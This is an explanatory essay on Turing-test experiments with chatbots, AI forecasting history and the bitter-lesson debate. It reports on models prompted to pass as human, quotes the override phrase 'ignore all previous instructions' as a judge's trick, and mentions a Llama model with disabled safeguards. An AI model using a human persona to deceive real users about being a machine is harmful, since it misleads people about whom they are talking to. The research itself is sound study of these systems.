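Chatbots have passed the three-party Turing test, in which a judge questions a person and a machine at once. In the best-known experiment, judges picked one model as the human in 73% of games. The models that passed were talking to untrained judges by text, and most had been given detailed instructions on how to seem human, so people still argue about how much the result means.

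### The first tests of language models

Human or Not, an online game from 2023, used the two-party test. More than 1.5 million people played, and each chat lasted two minutes. The bots ran on several large language models, which were prompted to imitate particular kinds of people. Wellyanto and colleagues report that players were right 68% of the time overall and 60% of the time when the partner was a bot, so players mistook bots for people in 40% of their chats with them. Two minutes leaves time for only a few messages, and *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), which describes a test with both AI and human judges, classes the game as a measure of short-term deception.

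Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran five-minute two-party tests of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. In the first test, from October 2023, they tried eight versions with different prompts and settings. Judges called the best version human 49.7% of the time, compared with 66% for real people. ELIZA did better than three of the eight versions.

For a second test in 2024, Jones and Bergen wrote a prompt describing a young person who was brief, used slang, made occasional spelling mistakes and didn't take the game very seriously. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%. They concluded that GPT-4 had passed, because judges identified it no better than chance. In *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) noticed that the character was a lot like Eugene Goostman, the invented 13-year-old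 of the 2014 contest. They suspected that the prompt explained the result.

### Why the three-party test is harder

In a two-party test, the judge can compare the hidden player only with his own idea of how people and machines write. He may also be biased toward one answer, and if he calls nearly everyone human, almost any program will pass. In a three-party test, he knows that exactly one of the two hidden players, whom researchers call witnesses, is a person, and he can ask both the same question. A program then wins only if it seems more human than the person it is paired with.

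Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and real people human 67% of the time. If judges' impressions of how human each witness seems follow bell curves of the same width for people and GPT-4, these figures put the average person about a third of a standard deviation above the average GPT-4 chat. A judge who met one of each would then pick the person about 60% of the time. In actual three-party tests, judges picked out models of that generation more than 90% of the time.

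### The San Diego experiments

Jones and Bergen released the first results of their own three-party test in 2025. The full study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in May 2026.

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students from their university and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person signed up for eight rounds, four as a judge and four as the human witness. The judge had up to five minutes to question two witnesses in side-by-side chats, as in a messaging app. The typical game had only eight messages. Jones and Bergen preregistered the study by publicly filing their hypotheses and methods of analysis before collecting the data, so they could not choose a flattering analysis afterwards. They analysed 1,023 games.

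The machine was GPT-4.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, GPT-4o or ELIZA. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Llama were given a persona prompt, which told them to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. In other games, they were given a plainer prompt, which told them that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that they were human. Both prompts included the rules, recent news and facts that the human players would know, such as the payment for taking part. The software also gave each model a name, a city and the local time.

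Fast typing would have exposed the models, so the software delayed each reply by one second, plus 0.3 seconds per character in the reply, 0.03 seconds per character in the judge's last message, and a short random pause. A 40-character answer to a 50-character question took about 15 seconds.

The table gives the win rates.

| Machine | Students | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
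| Llama with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%, the rate that guessing would produce. Inattentive judges would let any machine pass under this rule, but the judges in this study correctly chose the person over ELIZA 77% of the time.

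GPT-4.5 with the persona did better than the rule requires. In both groups, its win rate was significantly above the 50% expected if judges were guessing. Llama's pass is less certain. Among the students it won 49 of 108 games (45%), and with so few games the margin of error is about 9 points, so its true win rate among them could be as low as 36%.

The students were better judges than the Prolific workers. They could ask about things that students on the same campus share, such as current slang or where to have lunch. Even so, they picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student in more than two-thirds of the games in which the model used the persona.

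### Which questions exposed the machines

Judges made small talk in 61% of games, asking about jobs or what the witness had done that day. They asked about feelings, opinions or humour in half of all games, asked outright whether the witness was human in 19%, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

Asking about the weather or about human experiences worked worst, probably because the models had been trained on huge amounts of writing about things like being in love. Judges did best when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words or random keys, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few judges tried either. Jones and Bergen could not tell whether these tricks worked or whether good judges happened to use them. Robert French had also recommended made-up words, but he advised collecting people's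 answers beforehand, which nobody in San Diego had done.

After each game the judges gave their reasons. Many cited writing style or the flow of the conversation, and some had only a feeling. In the 2025 version of their paper, Jones and Bergen quote a judge who was 87% sure that one witness, in fact GPT-4.5, had "human vibes" and the other had "human imitation vibes". Another judge chose ELIZA because the real person had been hostile.

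Judges were right most often when they noticed how a witness handled questions, such as always answering with another question, or noticed that a witness didn't know something. One wrote, "They didn't know something that any AI should know." To pass as human, a modern model therefore has to withhold much of the information it could give. Turing expected machines to need this kind of pretence, though he was thinking of arithmetic.

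### The persona prompt

Without the persona prompt, GPT-4.5's win rate halved and was not significantly higher than ELIZA's. Jones and Bergen had chosen the persona after trying five prompts on seven models, so one could argue that they passed the test, using GPT-4.5 as a tool.

Jones and Bergen answer that every program needs instructions. People wrote all of ELIZA's rules, and a chatbot without a prompt would fail for the trivial reason that it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model, which would then need no prompt. This is a good argument that a machine can pass, since Turing did not forbid programmers to prepare their machine, but it doesn't show that the model knows how to pass. Bergen accepted this distinction in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, where he said that the models can seem human but may be less able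 to work out how to do so.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the game that their human players received and asked it to write its own prompt. They added only an instruction to make each answer about as long as the person's. In May 2026, 36 people played the game in Finnish. A judge typed a question, saw one answer from a person and one from the model, and chose between them, repeating this at least three times before giving a final verdict. Games had no time limit and took between 30 and 100 minutes.

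The researchers had preregistered a prediction that the judges would beat chance. Models train on much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish is very different from the formal written language. But 17 of the final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 judges were undecided.

This is good evidence that a recent model can write its own persona, but the result is imprecise. With only 36 verdicts, the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from below chance to about two-thirds. Matching the length of the answers also removed a clue that judges would have in an ordinary chat.

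The Finnish judges misled themselves in an interesting way. The researchers scored each kind of clue by

(right choices − wrong choices) / all choices

where guessing gives 0. The score was −0.35 in the 58 rounds where judges relied on language, such as slang, grammar or typing errors. It was 0.14 when they looked for signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, and 0.29 when they tested for known weaknesses of chatbots. In a round that the researchers use to illustrate the language error, the judge had asked what advice the players would give to their ten-year-old selves. The judge picked the answer with a missing comma and words like "gonna". People have learned that chatbots write correctly and formally, and a model that knows this can simply write the other way.

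Knowing a community's language may not be enough to pass as a member, though. In an earlier test among rock climbers, a model used climbing slang fluently and had its facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

### Untrained judges

None of the San Diego judges had any training in spotting machines. Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequency of chatbot use made a consistent difference to how well judges did. However, the judges reported their own knowledge and use, and using a chatbot every day is not the same as practising telling people from machines.

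In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Nature Human Behaviour, October 2026), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, such as captioning a picture, giving a word that another word brings to mind, naming objects in a photograph and holding a conversation. Then, in 72,191 tests, 1,916 people and 10 programs judged whether a person or a machine had produced the answers. Most of these were "Turing-like" rather than Turing tests, because the judge read one answer or a finished conversation and did not question anyone.

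People did little better than chance. They recognised the human side of the conversations 66% of the time and the machine side 47% of the time, an average of about 57%. This is partly because some of the tasks gave them very little text to judge from, such as a one-word answer.

The team's 2025 preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, describes two attempts to find better judges. Thirty-three AI experts were better than other people at recognising machine answers, but no better at recognising human ones. Other judges practised first and were told after each attempt whether they were right, but their results improved only slightly, possibly by chance.

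The researchers also trained support-vector machines, the classifiers that had sorted cats from dogs in 2008, as judges. On picture captions these programs recognised 83% of the machines' answers and 72% of the people's, while human judges recognised 46% and 67%. So the captions contained clues that people missed. But programs trained on only as many examples as the human judges had did worse than the judges on captions and about equally well on conversations. Much of the programs' advantage came from having more examples, and nobody knows how good people would become with thousands.

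Judges who could ask their own questions did far better at first. In a live three-party test with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, they were right every time. The model sometimes refused a question by saying it was an AI program, and its answers differed from people's in length and timing. Zhang and colleagues then ran 188 more trials with 28 people and a version of Llama 3 that had its safeguards disabled. This time the judges made mistakes, though fewer in longer conversations. Their perfect score against GPT-3.5 therefore came partly from the model's training as a polite assistant, which persona prompts are designed to hide.

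Expertise seems to help a little, but the evidence comes mostly from finished texts and older models. Jones and Bergen suggest testing specialists in AI or psychology, judges who practise with feedback, and judges who earn money for correct answers. Until someone does this with a strong model and a good persona, the San Diego result applies only to ordinary judges.

### Longer conversations

Temtsin and colleagues at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand let judges talk for as long as they liked, because Turing set no time limit for the game itself. They also ran Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, to get the comparison that Turing had proposed.

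Each game was run 37 times. Judges identified the computer, GPT-4-Turbo, in 36 of its games (97%), but told the man from the woman in only 16 of the man-woman games (43%). By Turing's comparison, the computer clearly failed. Judges took an average of 14 minutes to decide in the computer games and 24 minutes in the man-woman games, and only four of the 74 games ended within five minutes.

GPT-4-Turbo may have lost because of its prompt rather than the extra time. The prompt told it to make frequent grammatical errors but also to answer "in formal language", almost the opposite of the San Diego persona. GPT-4o, a newer model, won only 21% of its five-minute games without a persona, so GPT-4-Turbo might well have lost games of any length. Temtsin and colleagues found no significant link between how long a game lasted and whether the judge was right.

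Jones and Bergen tested the effect of time directly. They recruited 205 more people through Prolific for 396 games and made every game last the full 15 minutes. A typical conversation had 22 messages, and the judge held two at once. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59% of its 150 games, while Llama won 56% and ELIZA won 17%.

Both language models passed again in the longer games, though the extra time probably helped the judges a little. Among Prolific workers, Llama's win rate fell by about 10 points from 65% in the five-minute games, and ELIZA's fell by about the same amount from 27%. Either drop alone is small enough to be chance, but judges in the five-minute study had also done better against Llama in games that lasted longer.

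Fifteen minutes is just inside the range of 14 to 23 minutes that Temtsin and colleagues recommend for tests with a 50% pass mark. They consider 44 minutes close to no limit. The Finnish games often lasted that long, but the judges spent part of the time answering other people's questions. An hour or two of continuous questioning, as in a well-known bet on the Turing test, would be much harder for a model that has to keep an invented life consistent.

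### Voices and particular people

Machines do worse at passing for human when they have to speak instead of type. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of systems that converse in speech, people recognised about 84% of the dialogues between a person and a machine, and judged 73% of all the dialogues correctly. Nine AI models that judged the same material were right 45% of the time on average, and the best of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 63% of the time. Zhang's group found the reverse with written captions, where programs judged better than people, but those programs had been trained for the task, unlike these nine models.

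Another harder version of the test is the Personal Imitation Game, which Wellyanto and colleagues introduced in November 2026. The machine has to pass for a specific person, rather than for a stranger who could be any plausible human. The studies of imitated reviews and social media posts suggest that this is difficult, since software could still detect the model's own style in the imitations. But a judge reading a few short messages may be easier to fool than the software.

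### Humanlikeness and intelligence

The San Diego results are the best evidence that the test does not measure intelligence very well. GPT-4o without a persona won about the same share of games as ELIZA, although GPT-4o can write programs and explain physics while ELIZA rearranges its user's sentences. Some judges thought ELIZA was human because it didn't behave like the AI they knew. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". Ignorance was also among the most reliable signs that a player was human, so a model could do better by appearing less intelligent than it was.

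In UC San Diego's account of the study, Bergen says the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". In 1950 intelligence was the main thing machines lacked, so a test of whether a machine seemed human also tested intelligence. Judges today assume that a machine can do arithmetic and answer factual questions, and look for personality instead.

Jones and Bergen argue that a few tricks of style would not have been enough, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person answering the same judge. It had to follow the conversation, answer sensibly and stay in character. ELIZA could do none of this and lost most of its games. But the real people were not given a persona, and Jones and Bergen admit that these people might have equalled GPT-4.5 if they had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

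That would also explain how a machine can seem more human than people do. A judge compares each witness with his own ideas of a person and an AI. GPT-4.5 with its persona seemed more like the judges' idea of a person, and less like their idea of an AI, than the average volunteer did. These ideas will change as people get used to chatbots that use casual words like "gonna", so the same prompt may work less well in a few years.

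The Turing test measures deception, whether or not it also measures intelligence. Jones calls it "a game about lying for the models" and thinks people should be much less confident that a stranger online is human.

### Which definitions of passing have been met?

The easiest standard is Turing's forecast that judges would be right at most 70% of the time after five minutes. GPT-4.5 and Llama met it even without a persona, with judges right 64% and 62% of the time. With one, both also met the usual modern standard, that judges do no better than chance in a three-party test. GPT-5 and Llama met this standard in 15-minute tests.

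Turing's comparison with the man who imitates a woman is harder to settle. In New Zealand, judges were wrong about the man and woman 57% of the time. The win rates of GPT-5 (59%) and GPT-4.5 (73%) are at least as high, but the models' judges were Americans and online volunteers who played under different rules, and the New Zealand figure comes from only 37 games. A fair comparison would require the same judges, or similar ones, to play both the man-woman game and the machine game, using a strong model.

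Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, which is more reasonably counted as a pass than as a failure. A very strict reader could call it a failure because the judges could tell the two witnesses apart, and would have been right 73% of the time if they had reversed their choices. But some people also seem more human than others, and one of them might beat the average volunteer just as often.

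No published result covered here shows a chatbot passing a Turing test against prepared experts, over several hours, in speech, or while imitating a particular person. Most of the failures involved models that are now old. Even the newest model in any of the typed tests, ChatGPT 5.2, is well behind the best chatbots of late 2026, which may be able to pass some of these harder versions if tested.

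## How accurate were the predictions, and what caused the delays?

Turing expected machines to do by about 2000 what GPT-4.5 and Llama did in 2025. Most forecasts from the 1950s and 1960s were decades too optimistic, but some later ones were too pessimistic. In the table, "too early" means the predicted date came before the actual date.

| Who | Made | Forecast | Due | Met | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
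| Turing | 1950 | Judges right at most 70% of the time after five minutes | about 2000 | 2025 | 25 years too early |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | 1997 | 30 years too early |
| Papert's group at MIT | 1966 | A program names objects such as cups | August 1966 | about 2012 | 46 years too early |
| McCarthy and Michie | 1968 | A program beats David Levy | 1978 | 1989 | 11 years too early |
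| Kasparov | 1988 | No computer beats a grandmaster before 2000 | 2000 or later | 1988 | at least 11 years too late |
| Deep Thought's builders | 1990 | Its successor might beat Kasparov | 1992 at the earliest | 1997 | 5 years too early |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1990 | A computer beats the world chess champion | by 2000 | 1997 | correct |
| Experts asked about Asirra | 2007 | Over 60% on cats and dogs needs a major advance | no date | 2008 | wrong within months |
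| Ray Kurzweil | 1999 | A computer passes the Turing test | by 2029 | undecided | |

Some of these dates are debatable. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, counts Simon and Newell's ten years from the publication of their paper in 1958, which makes the forecast due in 1968. Turing's prediction was only 14 years late if Eugene Goostman's 33% in 2014 is accepted. The Summer Vision Project is the hardest to assign a date to, because programs could recognise familiar objects on a plain background by the mid-1990s, while AlexNet could name everyday objects in ordinary photographs in 2012.

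Levy was right about 1978 and won his bet, but the computer champion he had called science fiction in 1973 arrived 24 years later.

Chess forecasts improved once there was a trend to extend. In 1957 no program played well enough to have a rating. By 1990 Hsu's group could plot the ratings of several machines against their speed, and Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer, also based his forecast on the rise in ratings. Hsu's group was five years out, partly because its machine never reached the planned billion positions a second. Armstrong, in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, a summary of a study of five well-known cases, also concludes that models beat expert judgement. The experts asked about Asirra had no similar trend to extend.

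### Famous forecasts and ordinary ones

People remember these forecasts partly because they were so wrong or so right, which makes them a poor sample. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions includes only forecasts that have failed or are still open. In 2002, Wired described the opposite problem, writing that people tend to remember the few correct predictions because the forecasters want the credit. Kurzweil says that 86% of the 147 predictions he made in 1999 about 2009 were right to within a year, but he graded them himself.

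*Accuracy of AI Predictions*, by the research group AI Impacts, suggests that optimistic people are more likely to become AI experts and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. In the early 1970s Donald Michie, one of the men who bet against Levy, surveyed 63 researchers about human-level AI. According to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, they were more pessimistic than the six people whose public statements from the early years are in the main collection of forecasts. A survey and a set of public statements are not quite comparable, but the typical researcher of the time was probably more cautious than Simon.

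Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. Forecasts often differed by fifty years. About a third (34 of 95) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. That range is near enough to interest people but too distant for the forecast to be proved wrong soon. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found little support for it. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

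The study's explanation was that experts judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, which AI forecasters rarely do. This is plausible, but the study could not measure accuracy. Nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so all 15 forecasts that had come due were necessarily wrong.

The study's best-known finding, that experts' forecasts looked just like other people's, came from a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column in their spreadsheet. They thought it recorded whether the forecaster was an expert, but it recorded whether the forecast relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument. As a result, Kurzweil and Moravec were in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the forecasts again.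 People working on human-level AI put its arrival 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their forecasts, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. These differences come from small samples.

Forecasts of narrower achievements are easier to check. According to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risks, predictions on 152 questions about AI on the forecasting website Metaculus were better than chance but worse than the site's average. In a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, reports that the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts.

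But researchers' later forecasts have been too pessimistic about some tasks and too optimistic about others. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares researchers' forecasts for particular tasks with what happened. They expected a program that could write simple sorting code in 2026, but it came in 2021. They expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but none had done so when the magazine drew up its list. Moravec would probably have expected both errors.

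### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

In 1999, Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. He recalls in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025) that Stanford University held a conference in about 2000 to examine the prediction, and that several hundred AI experts thought it would take 100 years.

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. This was the first wager registered with the Long Now Foundation, which encourages long-term thinking. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

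Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules, which he drew up in consultation with Kapor. Each man appoints one member of a committee, and those two choose a third. The committee picks three judges and three human witnesses. The judges do not have to be experts, though the committee could choose some. Each judge chats by text with the computer and with each of the three people for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews. The witnesses may invent life stories. Each judge then decides whether each witness is a person or a machine, and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer passes if it meets two conditions:

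- At least two of the three judges think it is human.
- Its median rank, the middle one of its three ranks, is at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three people.

Suppose the judges rank the computer 3, 2 and 1, so its median rank is 2. If the people's median ranks are 4, 3 and 1, the computer fails, because its median equals or exceeds only one of theirs.

This rule is demanding. Even if the judges couldn't tell the computer from the people and ranked all four at random, the computer would pass only 9 times in 16 (56%), assuming each judge calls the lowest-ranked witness the machine and the others human. Each session has at least three such trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass. Kurzweil can ask for a session before 2029 if he pays for it, though the foundation doesn't have to run more than two before the final one.

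In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), Kapor argued that people learn mainly from experience. Much of what they know from their bodies, feelings and surroundings is tacit, meaning that they cannot put it into words. He argued that a computer that learned by reading would never find this knowledge, because nobody had written it down. He could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on a college entrance exam, but he thought it could not fool "a smart judge bent on exposing it" who asked it questions about being human.

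Kurzweil based his argument on the growth of computing. He estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 operations a second, from 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 operations a second per connection. He expected ordinary chips to reach this before 2020. For the software, he expected scientists to scan the brain, work out the methods of each region and copy them. He thought they could manage this because the genome holds only about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, and the brain gets most of its complexity from learning. The machine would then educate itself by reading all of human literature and millions of websites. He thought a virtual body would be enough, and that engineers could copy emotion like other abilities of the brain.

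Kurzweil was right about the hardware, since the fastest supercomputer passed 2 × 10^16 operations a second by 2013, but wrong about the software. He expected builders to copy the regions of the brain first and have the machine learn by reading last, whereas the builders of today's chatbots skipped the copying and went almost directly to the reading. Kapor's argument has done worse so far. Chatbots learned from the written material he thought inadequate, and in San Diego the judges who asked about human experiences were among the least successful. But those judges were untrained volunteers with a few minutes each, and Kapor had a much tougher judge in mind.

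The bet was still open in December 2026, because only a test under its own rules counts and none appears to have taken place. *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) and many other news reports treated the San Diego study as settling the matter, but the longest games in that study lasted 15 minutes, split between two witnesses.

Kurzweil has not claimed victory early. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he rejected the claim that Eugene Goostman had passed and predicted a long period of dubious claims. In the 2025 interview he said he had always expected about five years in which some people would say that machines had passed and others would not believe it. He thought this period had begun, and he kept his prediction of 2029. In autumn 2025, 525 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that a computer will pass the bet's test in time at 85% (Barnett, 2020, *Before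 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*).

### The missing computing power

The early forecasters had far less computing power than the eventual solutions needed.

| Goal | Computer when the forecast was made | What the solution used | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | IBM 704, 1958: about 5 positions a second | Deep Blue: 126 million positions a second | 25 million times as fast |
| Photographs | MIT's PDP-6, 1966: about 250,000 additions a second | AlexNet: about 5 × 10^17 calculations in training | 60,000 years of work for the PDP-6 |
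| Conversation | Manchester University's computer, 1950: under 1,000 instructions a second | GPT-3: 3 × 10^23 calculations in training | at least 10 trillion years of work for the Manchester machine |

The chess figure for 1958 comes from a program by Alex Bernstein at IBM. The program considered seven moves at each of four plies, or 7^4 = 2,401 final positions, and took about eight minutes. AlexNet's figure is an estimate. Its two graphics processors could have done about 1.5 × 10^18 calculations in five and a half days at full speed, but programs usually achieve only a fraction of that.

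Most of the delay in chess came from a lack of computing power. Shannon had described the method in 1950, and programmers knew the shortcut of alpha-beta pruning by 1958. By Kurzweil's figures, the computing power that a dollar buys rose from 0.000007 calculations a second in 1939 to about half a trillion in 2025, doubling roughly every 18 months. At that rate, a 25-million-fold increase takes about 37 years. So a forecaster in 1958 who knew this trend, and how fast a computer had to be to beat the champion, would have predicted about 1995. Nobody knew either, and Simon and Newell had no reason to think that speed was the obstacle, because they were counting on clever programs that examined few positions.

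Image classification also needed labelled pictures, and nobody could have collected ImageNet's before people had digital cameras and the web. Researchers had no practical way to train networks with several layers until the 1980s, which added to the delay. The Asirra experts, by contrast, underestimated what standard methods could already do.

Turing thought storage would hardly be a problem for a machine that could hold a conversation. He guessed that a billion binary digits would be enough, and home computers had more than that by 2000. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which take up about 2.8 trillion binary digits at 16 each, or 2,800 times Turing's figure. When Kapor and Kurzweil made their bet in 2002, the fastest computer in the world, Japan's Earth Simulator, would have needed nearly 300 years to do GPT-3's training calculations. Turing was right that writing the program by hand would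 take too long and that the machine would have to learn instead, but learning took far more text and calculation than he imagined.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues that general methods that use more computing power have always beaten methods that build in human knowledge in the long run. He says researchers tend to work as if their computers will stay the same speed, so adding what they know about chess or vision looks like the only way to improve. This helps for a while, but computing gets cheaper, and a simpler method that can use more of it overtakes theirs. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that can keep improving without limit as computing power increases. He calls the lesson bitter because researchers want methods built on their own understanding to win.

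Built-in human knowledge of chess was still useful when the goal was met in 1997, and took another twenty years to become obsolete. Sutton's account, in which the search-based Deep Blue defeated researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game, is therefore only partly true. People had written nearly all of Deep Blue's evaluation function, and the team concentrated on that function before the rematch because more speed would have added little. Sutton's account fits the later history better. AlphaZero learned its evaluation by playing against itself, and Stockfish's developers deleted their last hand-written rules in 2023.

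In vision, AlexNet easily beat the best hand-designed features, as Sutton would expect, but people had checked and sorted every picture it learned from. In *A Better Lesson*, written a week after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that the human work had only moved elsewhere. He points out that people designed convolutional networks to recognise an object anywhere in the picture, and that a network without this design would need vastly more computing to learn to do so. People also choose each network's structure and put their knowledge into the labels.

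Brooks thinks people could still improve such networks by building in abilities they lack. One network mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know stop signs are red and can recognise red in almost any light.

Brooks also objects to how much money and power AI uses. Large training runs were already too expensive for universities, chips were improving more slowly, and a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. He was right about the expense. A student trained AlexNet on two graphics cards, whereas GPT-3, a year after Brooks wrote, took about 600,000 times as many calculations. But slower chip improvement did not stop the growth, as he had expected it to, because companies bought far more chips.

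Brooks and Sutton are partly talking about different things. Learning from examples did beat rules written by experts, as Sutton says, but people had to supply the examples, as Brooks says. Labeling examples has a large advantage over writing rules, because paid workers can confirm that a picture shows a cat without being able to explain how they know. Their knowledge gets into the program without anyone having to write it down.

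Language models are a harder case. They replaced hand-written scripts like ELIZA's and improved steadily with more computing, but they learned from hundreds of billions of words that people had written. OpenAI also paid contractors to write and rank answers. In her slides of March 2026, language technology researcher Anna Rogers asks why models need more data as well as more computing if computing is the solution (Rogers).

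Sutton himself doubts that language models are an example of the bitter lesson. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", and that he expects programs that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel replied that a language model could be the starting point for such learning. Sutton agreed that nothing prevents this in principle, but said that in practice researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it.

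AlphaZero supports Sutton's argument, but it could learn by playing against itself because the rules of chess determine who has won. To pass a Turing test, a program must seem human, and it cannot learn how people talk by practising against itself. It needs examples from people, or people to practise with, however much computing power it has.

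## Did meeting these goals show what people had expected?

People expected only two of the three goals, chess and the Turing test, to show anything about thinking. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Turing thought that by 2000 people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Nobody made such claims for image classification tasks such as telling cats from dogs, which small children do easily.

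Papert's group had planned to find and describe each object before naming it. AlexNet named objects without working out their boundaries, so its success showed less about vision than Papert would probably have assumed.

Shannon was more careful than Newell, Shaw and Simon. He wrote in 1950 that a good chess program would force people either to admit that machines might think or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". After 1997, most people restricted the concept.

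### Chess as the fruit fly of AI

Geneticists learned much of how heredity works by breeding the fruit fly *Drosophila*. In the mid-1960s the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the Drosophila of AI. McCarthy (1989), in *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, recalled that Kronrod may have been defending himself against physicists who resented the computer time he spent on a chess match with Stanford. McCarthy liked the comparison. He imagined someone in 1910 telling the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan to study elephants, because elephants are useful and nobody wants better fruit flies. Morgan could have answered that flies breed in two weeks, live by the thousand in a bottle and cost little to feed. Chess had similar practical advantages for studying thinking.

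But McCarthy told an audience of chess programmers that their work had not filled this role. Most of them wanted to win tournaments or sell chess machines, and neither group had much reason to publish its methods. In an endgame position he gave as an example, a person sees that White's king can walk around a wall of pawns and capture one of them, while Black's king has to stay close enough to stop another pawn from becoming a queen. The plan takes about ten moves, and a person would find a 14-move version no harder. That morning McCarthy had asked competitors at the computer world championship to try the position. Every program solved it by brute force in 3 to 20 seconds, without needing anything like the plan.

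He was harsher in *AI as Sport* (1997), a book review in the journal Science that appeared a month after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Computer chess, he wrote, had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding flies for racing: "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". He listed three human abilities that the programs did without:

- People consider only the promising moves.
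- People who have rejected a move in one position reject it in similar positions too, unless something relevant has changed. The programs of 1997 rejected the same moves millions of times.
- People divide the board into regions and think about each one separately. On a board 8 squares by 32 they would play almost as well as usual, but a program that searched the whole board at once could not look far ahead.

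He wanted tournaments with severe limits on computing power, such as one second a move on an ordinary personal computer, so that programmers could win only by having better ideas.

Draughts, Nim and Go have exact rules too, so rules alone don't explain why chess got this role. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, a history of the subject, attributes it mostly to the customs around the game. Players had a notation that was easy to turn into data and a large library of recorded games. They also had ratings, which gave programmers a number to improve, and tournaments, which gave them an audience. Chess had prestige as well, and employers in the 1950s and 1960s looked for chess players when they hired programmers.

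Minimax search spread for equally practical reasons. It was easy to program (one version from 1976 fitted into 1,024 bytes), it tolerated mistakes, and it played better on every new computer. Few other parts of AI could show funders such steady progress. In 1980 the Fredkin Prize offered $100,000 to the first program to beat a world champion, which narrowed the aim further.

In 1958, Newell, Shaw and Simon valued a chess program as a deliberate attempt to simulate human thought, so it had to find good moves for the right reasons as well as win. Researchers soon dropped this condition, so the goal Deep Blue met was easier than the original one.

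Ensmenger concludes that computer chess produced little theory and, unlike the fruit fly, never gained a new role in research. That conclusion has not held up well. He reported hopes that Go, where brute force fails, might lead to more general methods, and it did. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016, and AlphaZero applied the same combination of learning and search to chess the next year. Writing about AlphaZero in Science, Kasparov said that machines' dominance had not ended chess's role as "a laboratory of cognition".

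It is harder to say how much the detour delayed progress. If researchers had chosen Go in the 1960s, they might have worked on learning sooner. But AlphaZero needed thousands of specialised chips, so they would probably still have waited decades for a champion-level program.

### Hofstadter's prediction

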